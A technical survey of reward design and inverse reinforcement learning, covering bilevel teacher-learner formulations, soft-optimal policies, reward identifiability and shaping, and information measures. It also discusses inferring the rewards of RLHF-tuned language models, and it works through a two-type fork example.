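# Reward design that makes a learner's behaviour informative: bilevel formulations and gradients

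## The teacher, the learner and the observer

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent chooses actions to collect reward, a number it receives after each action. Reward design means choosing those numbers, usually to produce a particular behaviour. Designers can also choose rewards so that an observer can infer the agent's original goal from its actions.

Reward design is needed to make behaviour informative because agents with different goals often act alike. A strong student and a middling one both get full marks on an easy exam, so it takes a harder exam to tell them apart. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the exam as one of its motivating cases. Another is an organisation that wants an environment in which employees and intruders behave differently enough to be distinguished.

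This kind of reward design involves three roles. The learner is the agent that plans or learns under the reward. It has a type, which is one of several possible hidden rewards or abilities. The teacher chooses the rewards, demonstrations or environment that the learner encounters. The observer watches the learner and infers its type. The teacher and the observer are often the same agent. Many papers call the learner the follower and the teacher the leader, principal or designer.

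### How the learner chooses

The usual model of the learner's situation is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

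A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory of states and actions, and the return of that trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when following $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and then following $\pi$.

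A learner that always takes the best action picks, in every state, an action with the highest value. A soft-optimal learner spreads its choices: it picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value divided by a temperature $\tau$. This rule comes out of a slightly altered objective. Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, let the learner maximise its discounted rewards plus, at every step, a bonus proportional to the entropy of its policy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities. With $\tau$ as the size of the bonus, the best policy satisfies

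$$Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^*(s')\big],\qquad V^*(s)=\tau\log\sum_{a}\exp\big(Q^*(s,a)/\tau\big),$$

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(Q^*(s,a)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{b}\exp\big(Q^*(s,b)/\tau\big)}.$$

At a high temperature the learner acts almost at random, and at a low one it almost always takes the best action.

The same exponential rule also serves as a model of human choice, in which people make a mistake less often the more value it loses. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) uses it that way, but puts the ordinary optimal values into the exponential. These assume that the learner will act perfectly from the next step on, whereas the soft $Q^*$ above includes the entropy bonuses still to come. The two rules coincide for a single choice but not over many steps.

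### A learner at a fork

A single choice illustrates the problem. A learner with temperature 1 reaches a fork and goes left or right, once. The learner is one of two types. Type 1 values left at 3, type 2 values left at 1, and both value right at 0. The observer considers the two types equally likely. The teacher may offer a payment $x$ for going right.

Nothing follows the choice, so the action values are the rewards, and a learner that values left at $v$ goes left with probability $1/(1+e^{-(v-x)})$. With no payment ($x = 0$), this probability is 0.953 for type 1 and 0.731 for type 2. Both types usually go left, so an observer learns little about a learner's type from seeing it go left. With a payment of $x = 2$, the probabilities become 0.731 and 0.269, so type 1 still usually goes left but type 2 now usually goes right.

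| Payment for right | Type 1 goes left | Type 2 goes left | Gap | Type 1, always best action | Type 2, always best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.222 | left | left |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.381 | left | tie |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.462 | left | right |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.381 | tie | right |
| 4 | 0.269 | 0.047 | 0.222 | right | right |

The payment affects whether the two types' different preferences show in their choices, but it doesn't make those preferences differ more. Type 1's preference for left exceeds type 2's by 2 at every $x$, because both types receive the same offer. The payment stops helping when it is too large. At 4, both types mostly take the money, and the gap between their choices is the same as with no payment.

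### The teacher's problem

In general form, the teacher solves

$$\max_{x}\;\; I\big(\text{behaviour of }\pi^*(x)\big)-\lambda\,h(x),\qquad \pi_i^*(x)=\arg\max_{\pi}\,J_i(\pi;\,R_i+x)\ \text{ for every type } i.$$

Here $x$ is the list of side payments, one number for each state and action where the teacher may add reward. $R_i$ is the hidden reward of type $i$, so a learner of that type plans for $R_i+x$. Its planning objective $J_i$ is expected return, plus the entropy bonus if the learner is soft-optimal. $\pi_i^*(x)$ is its best response, and $\pi^*(x)$ collects the best responses of all types. "Behaviour" means the trajectories these policies produce, or the part of them the observer sees. $I$ measures how much that behaviour reveals about the type, typically through an entropy or a divergence. $h(x)$ is the cost of the payments, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much information each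 unit of cost must yield.

This is a bilevel optimisation, an outer problem whose objective depends on the solution of an inner one. The teacher can influence the learner's policy only through its choice of $x$. Thoma and colleagues study the same structure with an arbitrary loss for the teacher and a random context that can represent the learner's type, and their examples include tax design. In most such work the teacher seeks its own reward. Wei and colleagues replace that reward with information. The general form above is theirs with the sign reversed, since they minimise the observer's remaining uncertainty plus cost.

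The notation leaves two modelling choices implicit. The first is that $x$ is public. The teacher does not know which type is present, so it posts a single offer for all of them, though Wei and colleagues allow types to value the same offer differently. The second is what $h$ measures. In the larger of their experiments, Wei and colleagues charge for the sum of all posted payments, whether or not anyone collects them. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, instead cap the amount that the teacher expects to pay out. At the fork, a posted payment of 2 costs 2 by the first accounting but 1 by the second, because the learner, averaged over the two types, goes right half the time.

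Best response is also a consequential assumption. The learner plans for $R_i+x$ as though the offer were a fact about the world, without considering why someone is offering money for going right or what the observer will conclude. Zhang and Parkes call such a learner myopically rational. The formula cannot represent a type 2 learner that turns the money down to pass for type 1.

### Why a soft-optimal learner helps

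The general form is well defined only if $\pi^*(x)$ is a single policy. A learner that always takes the best action may have several equally good ones, and then the inner problem does not determine which policy the teacher gets. *A Sensitivity-Based Method for Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025) contains an example in which the outer player chooses $x$ to minimize $x^2+y^2$, and the inner player chooses $y$ between 0 and 1 to minimize $-xy$. At $x=0$, every $y$ is equally good for the inner player, but the outer player's objective is $y^2$, so its value depends on which $y$ the inner player chooses.

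The two standard ways to handle ties are the optimistic formulation, which assumes they break in the outer player's favour, and the pessimistic one, which assumes they break against it. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) describes the optimistic version as more tractable because it reduces to a single-level problem under suitable convexity and smoothness conditions; the pessimistic version in effect adds a third level, a search for the tied solution that is worst for the outer player.

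In the fork, whether a best payment exists depends on how the learner breaks ties. Suppose both types always take the best action and the teacher pays for the posted offer. Any payment strictly between 1 and 3 separates the types perfectly, so if the information is worth the money, the teacher wants the cheapest payment that separates them. At exactly 1, type 2 is indifferent. If it goes right, the best payment is 1. If it goes left, 1 fails and no best payment exists, because for any payment above 1 that works, a smaller one also works.

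Earlier work on best-action learners had to handle this explicitly. Zhang and Parkes add a constraint that the intended action beat every other by at least a small margin $\varepsilon$. At the fork, with $\varepsilon=0.1$, this requires an incentive between 1.1 and 2.9. Zhang, Chen and Parkes (2009), in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, plan for the learner taking whichever of its equally good choices is worst for the teacher.

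Even without an exact tie, a best-action learner is awkward to design for, because its policy stays the same as the reward changes and then jumps. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a simple example, in which an agent on a line with reward $cx$, where $x$ is its position, should go right for every positive $c$ and left for every negative one. A small change in $c$ has no effect on the policy unless $c$ crosses zero. A teacher who tries to improve the payment through small adjustments therefore gets no guidance from such a learner. At the fork, the best-action types look identical for every payment below 1, so moving from 0.5 to 0.6 appears worthless.

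Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that the jump is general. Changing the reward by at most $\delta$ everywhere changes the optimal action values by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, but the optimal action can still change abruptly. If two actions tie for best in a state, we can raise the value of one by $\varepsilon$ and work backwards through the value equations to the reward that would produce the new values. That reward differs from the original by at most $\varepsilon(1+\gamma)$, but it makes the raised action the only best one, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Choosing uniformly at random among tied actions does not remove the jump. With $m$ tied actions, the distribution over actions still changes by a total variation distance (half the summed absolute change in probabilities) of $(m-1)/m$, which is at least one half.

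The soft-optimal policy has neither defect. Its value equation is a contraction, meaning that applying it to two guesses at the value function shrinks the distance between them to at most $\gamma$ times what it was. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, repeated application leads every guess to the same answer. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) uses this argument to show that the optimal soft value function is unique, and the exponential rule then yields exactly one policy. Uniqueness is also the main technical reason for the entropy bonus in *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Thoma and colleagues add that the policy is differentiable in $x$, which lets a teacher follow a gradient.

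Xu also bounds how fast the policy can move. For a single reward function, changing the reward by at most $\delta$ shifts the action probabilities in any state by a total variation distance of at most

$$\frac{\delta}{2\tau(1-\gamma)}.$$

At the fork, with one step and temperature 1, raising the reward by 0.1 changes the probability of going left by at most 0.05. The bound weakens quickly for patient, nearly deterministic learners. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\tau=0.1$, the factor in front of $\delta$ is 500, so a reward change of 0.002 raises the bound to 1, which is no restriction on a change in probability.

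So softness makes the teacher's calculation easier but the learner's behaviour less informative to the observer. At a payment of 2, the actions of best-action learners would identify them completely, while those of soft-optimal learners would do so only partly, with probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269 at temperature 1, and 0.881 and 0.119 at temperature 0.5. Thoma and colleagues cite results showing that the soft problem approaches the hard one as the temperature goes to zero, so a teacher can get close to the best-action case by lowering the temperature, but this loses the smoothness. The outer problem is still not easy when it is smooth. Thoma and colleagues prove convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient vanishes, but that point may not be the best $x$.

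### Which way the information flows

So far, the learner has known its reward and the observer has not, and a good $x$ makes the learner's behaviour reveal that reward to the observer. The observer's task is inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward function from observed behaviour. The usual difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues use "the learner" for what is here the observer, and "the expert" for what is here the learner.

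Information can also pass from the teacher to the learner. In *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024) consider a teacher who knows the task and a good policy for it, and a learner that still performs badly. The teacher looks for a reward function that speeds up learning. In their definition, a reward is informative if the learner's policy performs well on the true task after an update with that reward. This is also a bilevel problem, but the inner level is a learning step instead of a finished plan, and nobody has to infer anything from the learner's behaviour.

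A reward can be good in one sense and bad in the other. Suppose the teacher wants a type 1 learner to master going left. The reward of 2 for going right more than doubles the gap between the types, which helps an observer tell them apart, but it also cuts the type 1 learner's rate of going left from 0.953 to 0.731.

Some work alternates between inferring a learner's reward and influencing its behaviour. In Zhang and Parkes, a teacher wants valuable behaviour from a learner whose reward it does not know. The teacher offers incentives, sees how the learner responds, rules out the rewards that would have produced a different response, and uses what it has inferred to make a better offer.

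### Payments, demonstrations and environments

Side payments are the easiest method to analyse because $x$ is just added to the reward. They require the teacher to have something the learner wants.

Changing the environment does not require this. Kleine Buening and colleagues use mazes with three goal squares and some squares of lava. The expert walks to the nearest goal and avoids the lava, so in one fixed maze it visits the same goal every time, and more watching doesn't reveal the other two. When the observer chooses a new maze for each round, the expert's routes reveal all three goals and most of the lava. In the general form, $x$ then stands for the transition probabilities, and the hidden reward does not change. Zhang, Chen and Parkes treat payments as a special case of such changes, alongside obstacles, lighting and the layout of a website.

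The two means are not always interchangeable. At the fork, a toll of 2 on the left-hand path has the same effect as a payment of 2 on the right. A detour that only delays the left-hand reward can't replace either one, because discounting multiplies the 3 and the 1 by the same factor, so both types still prefer left however long the detour is.

Demonstrations mostly carry information from teacher to learner. The teacher acts, and the learner infers from the actions what the task is or how the world behaves, so the design question is what the teacher should show. Walsh and Goschin (2012), in *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments*, observe that earlier work had improved the learners while the teacher still demonstrated one fixed policy. They instead let the teacher choose what to demonstrate, including different policies for different parts of the environment.

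## What behaviour can reveal about a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs a model of how rewards lead to actions, and the soft-optimal policy provides one. If the learner is of type $i$, its trajectory has probability

$$P(s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots\mid i)=\rho(s_0)\prod_t \pi_i^*(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states. Read as a function of $i$, this is the likelihood. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the observer's prior belief $p(i)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. The starting state and the transitions have the same probability for every type, so they cancel and only the choices matter:

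$$p(i\mid\text{data})=\frac{p(i)\prod_t\pi_i^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\sum_j p(j)\prod_t\pi_j^*(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

At the fork, the observer starts with a belief of 0.5 in each type. The table shows its belief in type 1 after one or two visits.

| Observed choices | No payment | Payment of 2 for right |
|---|---|---|
| left | 0.566 | 0.731 |
| right | 0.150 | 0.269 |
| left, left | 0.629 | 0.881 |
| left, right | 0.187 | 0.500 |
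| right, right | 0.030 | 0.119 |

Each left turn multiplies the odds on type 1 by 2.72 with the payment but by only 1.30 without it, so the observer needs four left turns without the payment to learn as much as from one with it. A right turn is stronger evidence without the payment, but then it happens on only 16% of visits.

The calculation assumes that the observer knows the temperature $\tau$. Doubling both the reward $R$ and the temperature leaves the policy unchanged, so an observer who doesn't know $\tau$ can at best recover the ratio $R/\tau$.

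### Fitting a whole reward function

When there is no short list of types, the observer can give the reward adjustable parameters $\theta$ and search for the values that make the observed actions most likely. Mao, Liu and colleagues do this in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026), for an observer who acts alongside the learner instead of only watching. They minimise the negative log-likelihood plus a small penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, and the gradient is

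$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla_\theta R_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla_\theta R_\theta(s_t^k,a_t^k)+\lambda\theta,$$

where $k$ runs over the $d$ observed trajectories. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as "this square is lava", then $\nabla_\theta R_\theta$ is just the list of features. The gradient then compares how much of each feature the modelled learner collects with how much the real one did. If the modelled learner steps on lava too often, the next update lowers the weight on lava. Apart from the penalty, the search stops when the totals match.

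Maximum-entropy IRL starts from that matching condition. Many policies reproduce the observed feature totals, so the method selects the one with the highest entropy, which assumes as little as possible beyond the data. The result is again a soft-optimal policy, and the reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers for the matching constraints.

A simpler version gives each whole trajectory a probability proportional to its transition probabilities times the exponential of its total reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, argue that this implicitly assumes a myopic learner, one that chooses by immediate reward alone. But with deterministic transitions, no discounting and temperature 1, a learner that plans all the way to the end produces exactly these trajectory probabilities. Its soft-optimal policy satisfies $\log\pi^*(a\mid s)=R(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s)$,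 and when this is summed along a trajectory, the value terms cancel except at the two ends.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot separate

Even if the observer watches forever and learns the policy exactly, many rewards still fit it. For example, adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises every action value by $c/(1-\gamma)$. This leaves the policy unchanged, because the exponential rule depends only on differences between action values.

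Reward shaping does the same with far more freedom. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and define

$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s).$$

Try $V'(s)=V^*(s)-\Phi(s)$ as the new value function. The new action values are then

$$Q'(s,a)=R'(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^*(s')-\Phi(s')\big]=Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s).$$

Substituting these into the soft value equation gives $\tau\log\sum_a\exp(Q'(s,a)/\tau)=V^*(s)-\Phi(s)$, which matches the guessed $V'$. The equation has only one solution, so the guess is correct. The potential lowers all the action values in a state by the same amount, so the policy does not change. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward is the special case $\Phi=-c/(1-\gamma)$.

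Cao and colleagues prove that for soft-optimal learners nothing else is possible. Given a policy $\pi$ that uses every action, each function $v$ of the state corresponds to exactly one reward that has $\pi$ as its soft-optimal policy and $v$ as its value function:

$$R(s,a)=\tau\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')]+v(s).$$

Any two of these rewards differ by a shaping term, which is set by one number per state. Counting gives the same result. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward has 400 entries. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves 100 free numbers in the reward, one per state.

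Suppose the left path at the fork leads to a room with a single exit, where the episode ends, and let $\gamma=0.9$. Type 1 receives 3 for turning left. A new type, type 3, receives nothing for turning left and 3.33 for leaving the room. Both types value turning left at 3 and do so with probability 0.953. Their rewards differ by a shaping term, with a potential of $-3.33$ in the room and 0 elsewhere. Behaviour shows that turning left is worth 3, but not whether the learner receives the reward at the turn or at the exit.

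Side payments can't separate types 1 and 3. The two types plan for $R_1+x$ and $R_3+x$, which still differ by the same shaping term, so they respond identically to every offer. Payments could separate them only if the types valued the same offer differently. More generally, an observer who knows the payments can subtract them from the reward it infers and is left with the same free potential. With soft-optimal learners, payments therefore reduce the number of observations needed to separate types whose policies already differ.

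That is often enough to pick the true reward from a finite list. The observer only needs every pair of rewards on the list to differ by more than a shaping term at states the learner visits. Types 1 and 2 meet this condition because their rewards differ by 2 for left and by 0 for right, whereas shaping adds the same amount to both actions of a single choice. With enough visits, the probability the observer assigns to the true type approaches 1. Recovering the full reward requires much more, and it matters for predicting the learner's behaviour after its surroundings change.

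A learner that always takes the best action reveals even less about the full reward. Cao and colleagues point out that a constant reward makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour. A best-action learner shows only which option it prefers, while the action frequencies of a soft-optimal learner also show by how much. For type 1, $\log(0.953/0.047)$ is about 3, which is the value of left to that type. A single action from a soft-optimal learner is weaker evidence about which of a few types it is, but many observations reveal the size of its preferences.

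### What a second environment adds

If the learner in the example discounts at 0.5 instead of 0.9, the reward of 3.33 in the room is worth 1.67 at the fork. Type 3 then goes left with probability 0.841, while type 1 still does so with probability 0.953. Changing the dynamics also separates the types. If the left path reaches the room only half the time and otherwise ends the episode, type 3 values left at 1.5 and takes it with probability 0.818. The two types' rewards differ by a potential that made their behaviour identical in the original environment but does not in either of the changed ones.

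Cao and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Two learners share a reward but differ in discount factor or transition probabilities, and the observer knows both policies and both environments. Each policy gives an expression for the reward with an unknown value function in it. Setting the two equal gives, for every state and action,

$$\tau\log\frac{\pi^1(a\mid s)}{\pi^2(a\mid s)}=\gamma_1\mathbb{E}^1_{s'}[v^1(s')]-v^1(s)-\gamma_2\mathbb{E}^2_{s'}[v^2(s')]+v^2(s).$$

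With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, this is a system of $|S||A|$ linear equations in $2|S|$ unknowns. They call the environments value-distinguishing if the equation

$$w(s)-\gamma_1\mathbb{E}^1_{s'}[w(s')]=\tilde w(s)-\gamma_2\mathbb{E}^2_{s'}[\tilde w(s')]\quad\text{for all }s,a$$

holds only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. In words, no change to the reward, other than adding a constant, counts as shaping in both environments at once. Under this condition, the two policies fix the reward up to a constant, if any single reward fits both.

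The condition is awkward to check in that form. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with an equivalent one that a computer can test directly. Let $T_a^i$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if

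$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_{|A|}} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_{|A|}}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1.$$

The required rank is one less than full because behaviour cannot reveal a constant added to the reward. When only the discount factor varies, the differences $T_{a_1}-T_{a_k}$ between the first action's transition matrix and each of the others must have rank $|S|-1$ when stacked together, which means the actions must differ enough in where they lead.

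Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 in every one. In a gridworld of 100 squares, observing two learners was enough when one's moves were random 40% of the time and the other's were random 20% of the time. Varying the discount factor alone also worked.

Some rewards stay hidden however many environments the observer sees. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem with an exogenous variable, one that evolves independently of the learner's actions and of everything else in the state. If the weather is such a variable, a learner that enjoys sunshine gets the same amount whatever it does, so the enjoyment never affects its choices.

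An observer may be able to predict behaviour without fully identifying the reward. In a gridworld with wind, observing four learners that faced different wind distributions was enough to predict optimal behaviour under any other wind distribution, although the reward remained undetermined. A model of company investment with 400 states gave a rank of 552, well short of the 799 needed to identify the reward. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, remaining capital and investment), they could recover the weights exactly.

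These results assume exact policies of soft-optimal learners. When the transitions are estimated, the rank can mislead because tiny errors change it. If each transition matrix is accurate to within $\epsilon$, Rolland and colleagues therefore require the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix to exceed $\epsilon\sqrt{2|A|}$ times the larger discount factor. With four actions and a larger discount factor of 0.9, this threshold is about $2.5\epsilon$.

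A teacher that keeps adjusting the learner's environment produces this variety without extra work. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) uses it to remove the shaping ambiguity for linear rewards, because the ambiguity would otherwise bias the teacher's gradient.

### Watching a learner improve

So far we have assumed that the learner finishes planning before anyone observes it. Early attempts can reveal things that finished behaviour doesn't. A driver learning a new circuit gets into dangerous situations that an expert would never enter, and the driver's corrections show which situations to avoid. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) uses this example to motivate its method, which infers a reward from the sequence of policies that a learner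 passes through.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R_\omega(s,a)=\omega^\top\phi(s,a)$, and that the learner moves its policy parameters $\theta$ in the direction that most increases its expected return. Write $\psi(\theta)$ for the discounted feature totals that the policy collects. The expected return is $\omega^\top\psi(\theta)$, so the learner's update is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha_t\nabla_\theta\psi(\theta_t)\,\omega,$$

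where $\alpha_t$ is its learning rate. The update is linear in the unknown weights. With $\Delta_t=\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t$ for the observed change and $\nabla\psi_t$ for $\nabla_\theta\psi(\theta_t)$, ordinary least squares over $m$ updates gives

$$\hat\omega=\Big(\sum_{t=1}^m\alpha_t^2\nabla\psi_t^\top\nabla\psi_t\Big)^{-1}\sum_{t=1}^m\alpha_t\nabla\psi_t^\top\Delta_t.$$

An observer usually sees a learner's trajectories but not its policy parameters, so the LOGEL algorithm first fits a policy to the trajectories from each stage of learning. It then alternates between estimating the learning rates and the reward weights. The update depends only on the product of the learning rate and the reward weights, so the overall scale of the reward stays unknown.

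The shaping ambiguity also remains. Along a trajectory, the discounted shaping terms cancel to leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$, and the learner cannot influence its starting state. Shaping therefore leaves the gradient of the return unchanged, so a learner that follows this gradient improves in the same way with or without it. If some combination of the features equals a shaping term, the matrix in the formula has no inverse, so the method avoids the ambiguity only when the chosen features allow no such combination.

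Ramponi and colleagues tested LOGEL in a gridworld with five regions, each with its own reward. With accurate gradient estimates, the observer recovered the reward weights from a single learning step. With only five short trajectories per policy, it needed several steps. Their error bound also contains a term that only better gradient estimates can remove, regardless of the number of learning steps, though this term made no visible difference in the experiment.

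LOGEL also worked on gridworld learners that don't follow the gradient, including Q-learning, which updates action values instead of policy parameters. Learning from a Learner, an earlier method that assumes the learner makes soft-optimal improvements, failed on a policy-gradient learner. On two simulated robots, LOGEL found rewards that trained new policies successfully, although learning was slower on one of the robots. Learning from a Learner failed on one robot, and T-REX, which infers a reward from ranked trajectories, failed on the other. The features used for inference differed from those of the true reward, so the robot results show that the inferred reward was useful but not that it matched the original.

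### Inferring the rewards of language models

Researchers can test reward inference on language models whose true reward they know. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on a reward model, which developers usually fit to human judgements. An observer can infer a reward by comparing the language model before and after this training, then check the inferred reward against the reward model.

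The mathematics is simple if we treat a whole response as a single action. RLHF usually penalises drift from the original model $\pi_0$, with a weight $\beta$. For prompt $q$ and response $y$, the best tuned model $\pi_E$ then satisfies

$$R(q,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_E(y\mid q)}{\pi_0(y\mid q)}+\beta\log Z(q).$$

The only remaining unknown is $Z(q)$, which is constant for each prompt. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) assume that the observer can sample from both the tuned model and the original but cannot read their probabilities. They train a network to pick out the tuned model's response from a set that also contains four responses from the original model, and use the network's score as the reward.

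Across five known reward models, the rank correlation between inferred and true reward was 0.81 to 0.89, and the two agreed on 84% to 88% of pairwise comparisons. New models trained on the inferred rewards did almost as well as the originally tuned ones, winning 46% to 49% of comparisons against them. But matching behaviour is weaker evidence of a recovered reward than it seems, because direct preference optimisation, which trains on the same contrast without a separate reward network, matched the tuned model slightly better. Beigi and colleagues accept that they have not identified the exact training reward and aim only for one that explains the change in behaviour.

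In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) show how loosely behaviour can constrain the reward inferred from it. They worked with two small Pythia models, of 70 and 410 million parameters, tuned to avoid toxic language. They looked for a reward that ranks non-toxic text from the tuned model above toxic text from the original. The inferred rewards classified text as toxic or not with 84% and 89% accuracy. Because they had already sorted the examples by toxicity, these figures partly measure how easy it is to train a toxicity classifier. Eight versions of the 70-million-parameter model's reward, saved at different points in training, performed about equally well, but some mainly punished toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. When the original tuning had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to chance (50%).

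In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) keep a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. They start with a bell-shaped prior over feature weights and update it in five rounds of paired responses. The distribution narrowed with each round. When they trained a model on the average reward after the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off mid-sentence. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the true one. The distribution may be too narrow, because their approximation treats the weights as independent, which tends to understate uncertainty when several weights can trade off against each other. The inferred reward ranked only 73% of pairs correctly for helpfulness, a less clear-cut goal, and moving from a model with 1 billion parameters to one with 8 billion barely helped.

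Reward shaping also arises in language models when each token, or word fragment, is treated as an action. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that a fine-tuned model's log-probability for a token equals a task reward plus a difference of potentials. When these log-probabilities are summed over a complete response, the potentials cancel except at the start and end. The observer can therefore compare the total rewards of two responses to the same prompt, but can't tell from the probabilities alone which tokens the reward came from.

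IRL has done worse on a language model agent with no known reward. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. They fitted a value to each state, using the model's internal activations as features, and assumed that the agent picks its next state by the exponential rule. The agent had four possible moves, and the fitted values predicted 29.2% of its actions in unseen states when it had to answer immediately and 45.2% when it reasoned first.

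The same method recovered much more structure from the actions of an optimal planner, so the activations were not the only obstacle. In three examples, the agent walked into a wall but correctly reported, when asked, that the way was blocked. An observer who assumes soft-optimal choice would treat those moves as evidence about the agent's reward, but they may only reflect a failure to act on information the agent could report.

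## Ways to measure how informative behaviour is

An observer at the fork may want to reduce its uncertainty about the type, guess the type correctly, build up evidence over many visits, or be certain within a few steps. Each aim gives a different criterion for $I$ in the teacher's problem, and the best payments can differ between criteria.

### Uncertainty about the type

Let $T$ be the type and $Y$ whatever the observer sees. The conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains on average:

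$$H(T\mid Y)=-\sum_y P(y)\sum_i p(i\mid y)\log_2 p(i\mid y).$$

The conditional entropy $H(T\mid Y)$ of the type $T$ given the observations $Y$ is 0 if the observations always identify the type, and $\log_2 n$ bits if they reveal nothing about which of $n$ equally likely types is present. Mutual information, $I(T;Y)=H(T)-H(T\mid Y)$, is how much the observations reduce the initial uncertainty about the type. The teacher can't change $H(T)$, so minimising the conditional entropy, as Wei and colleagues do, is the same as maximising mutual information.

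The observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty at the fork. Seeing one visit reduces this to 0.928 bits with no payment and to 0.840 bits with a payment of 2. The payment therefore raises mutual information from 0.072 to 0.160 bits, the most any payment gives.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same quantity to choose where an expert's next demonstration should start. They call it expected information gain and write it for a reward $r$ and a trajectory $\rho$ as

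$$\mathbb{E}_{r}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho\mid r}\big[\log p(\rho\mid r)-\log p(\rho)\big].$$

In this form the observer needs only the probability of a trajectory under each reward, and doesn't have to redo its inference for every simulated trajectory. To estimate the formula, it draws $N$ rewards from its current belief, simulates trajectories for each, and averages each trajectory's probability over the $N$ rewards to get $p(\rho)$. That average includes the reward that generated the trajectory, so the estimate can't exceed $\log N$, which is about 6.6 bits for 100 sampled rewards.

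A learner's actions can be hard to predict because the observer doesn't know the learner's type or because the learner chooses at random, so unpredictability alone is a poor measure of how informative they are. At a payment of 2, the observer's uncertainty about the next turn is 1 bit, of which 0.840 bits comes from the learner's own randomness. Bajgar and colleagues tested an earlier criterion based on predicted action entropy in a gridworld with a "jail" square that the expert can never leave. Every action there is equally good, so the expert picks at random, and the criterion led to endless requests for demonstrations from the jail.

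Mutual information handles any number of types and also works when the observer sees only part of the behaviour. Wei and colleagues build a hidden Markov model, a random process that the observer sees only through noisy signals. Its hidden state combines the learner's position, which changes, with the learner's type, which stays fixed. If a camera at the fork records the wrong direction 10% of the time, mutual information falls to 0.033 bits with no payment and 0.101 bits with a payment of 2.

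### The chance of a correct guess

If the observer has to name a type after watching, it should name the most probable one. Its chance of being right is

$$\sum_y\max_i\,p(i)\,P(y\mid i).$$

Smith (2011) surveys a theory of information leaks built on this quantity, which is one minus the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate any guesser can achieve. For two equally likely types, it equals one half plus half the total variation distance between their behaviours. At the fork, that distance is the difference between the two types' probabilities of going left, so the best guesser's accuracy rises from 0.611 with no payment to 0.731 with a payment of 2, which again gives the maximum.

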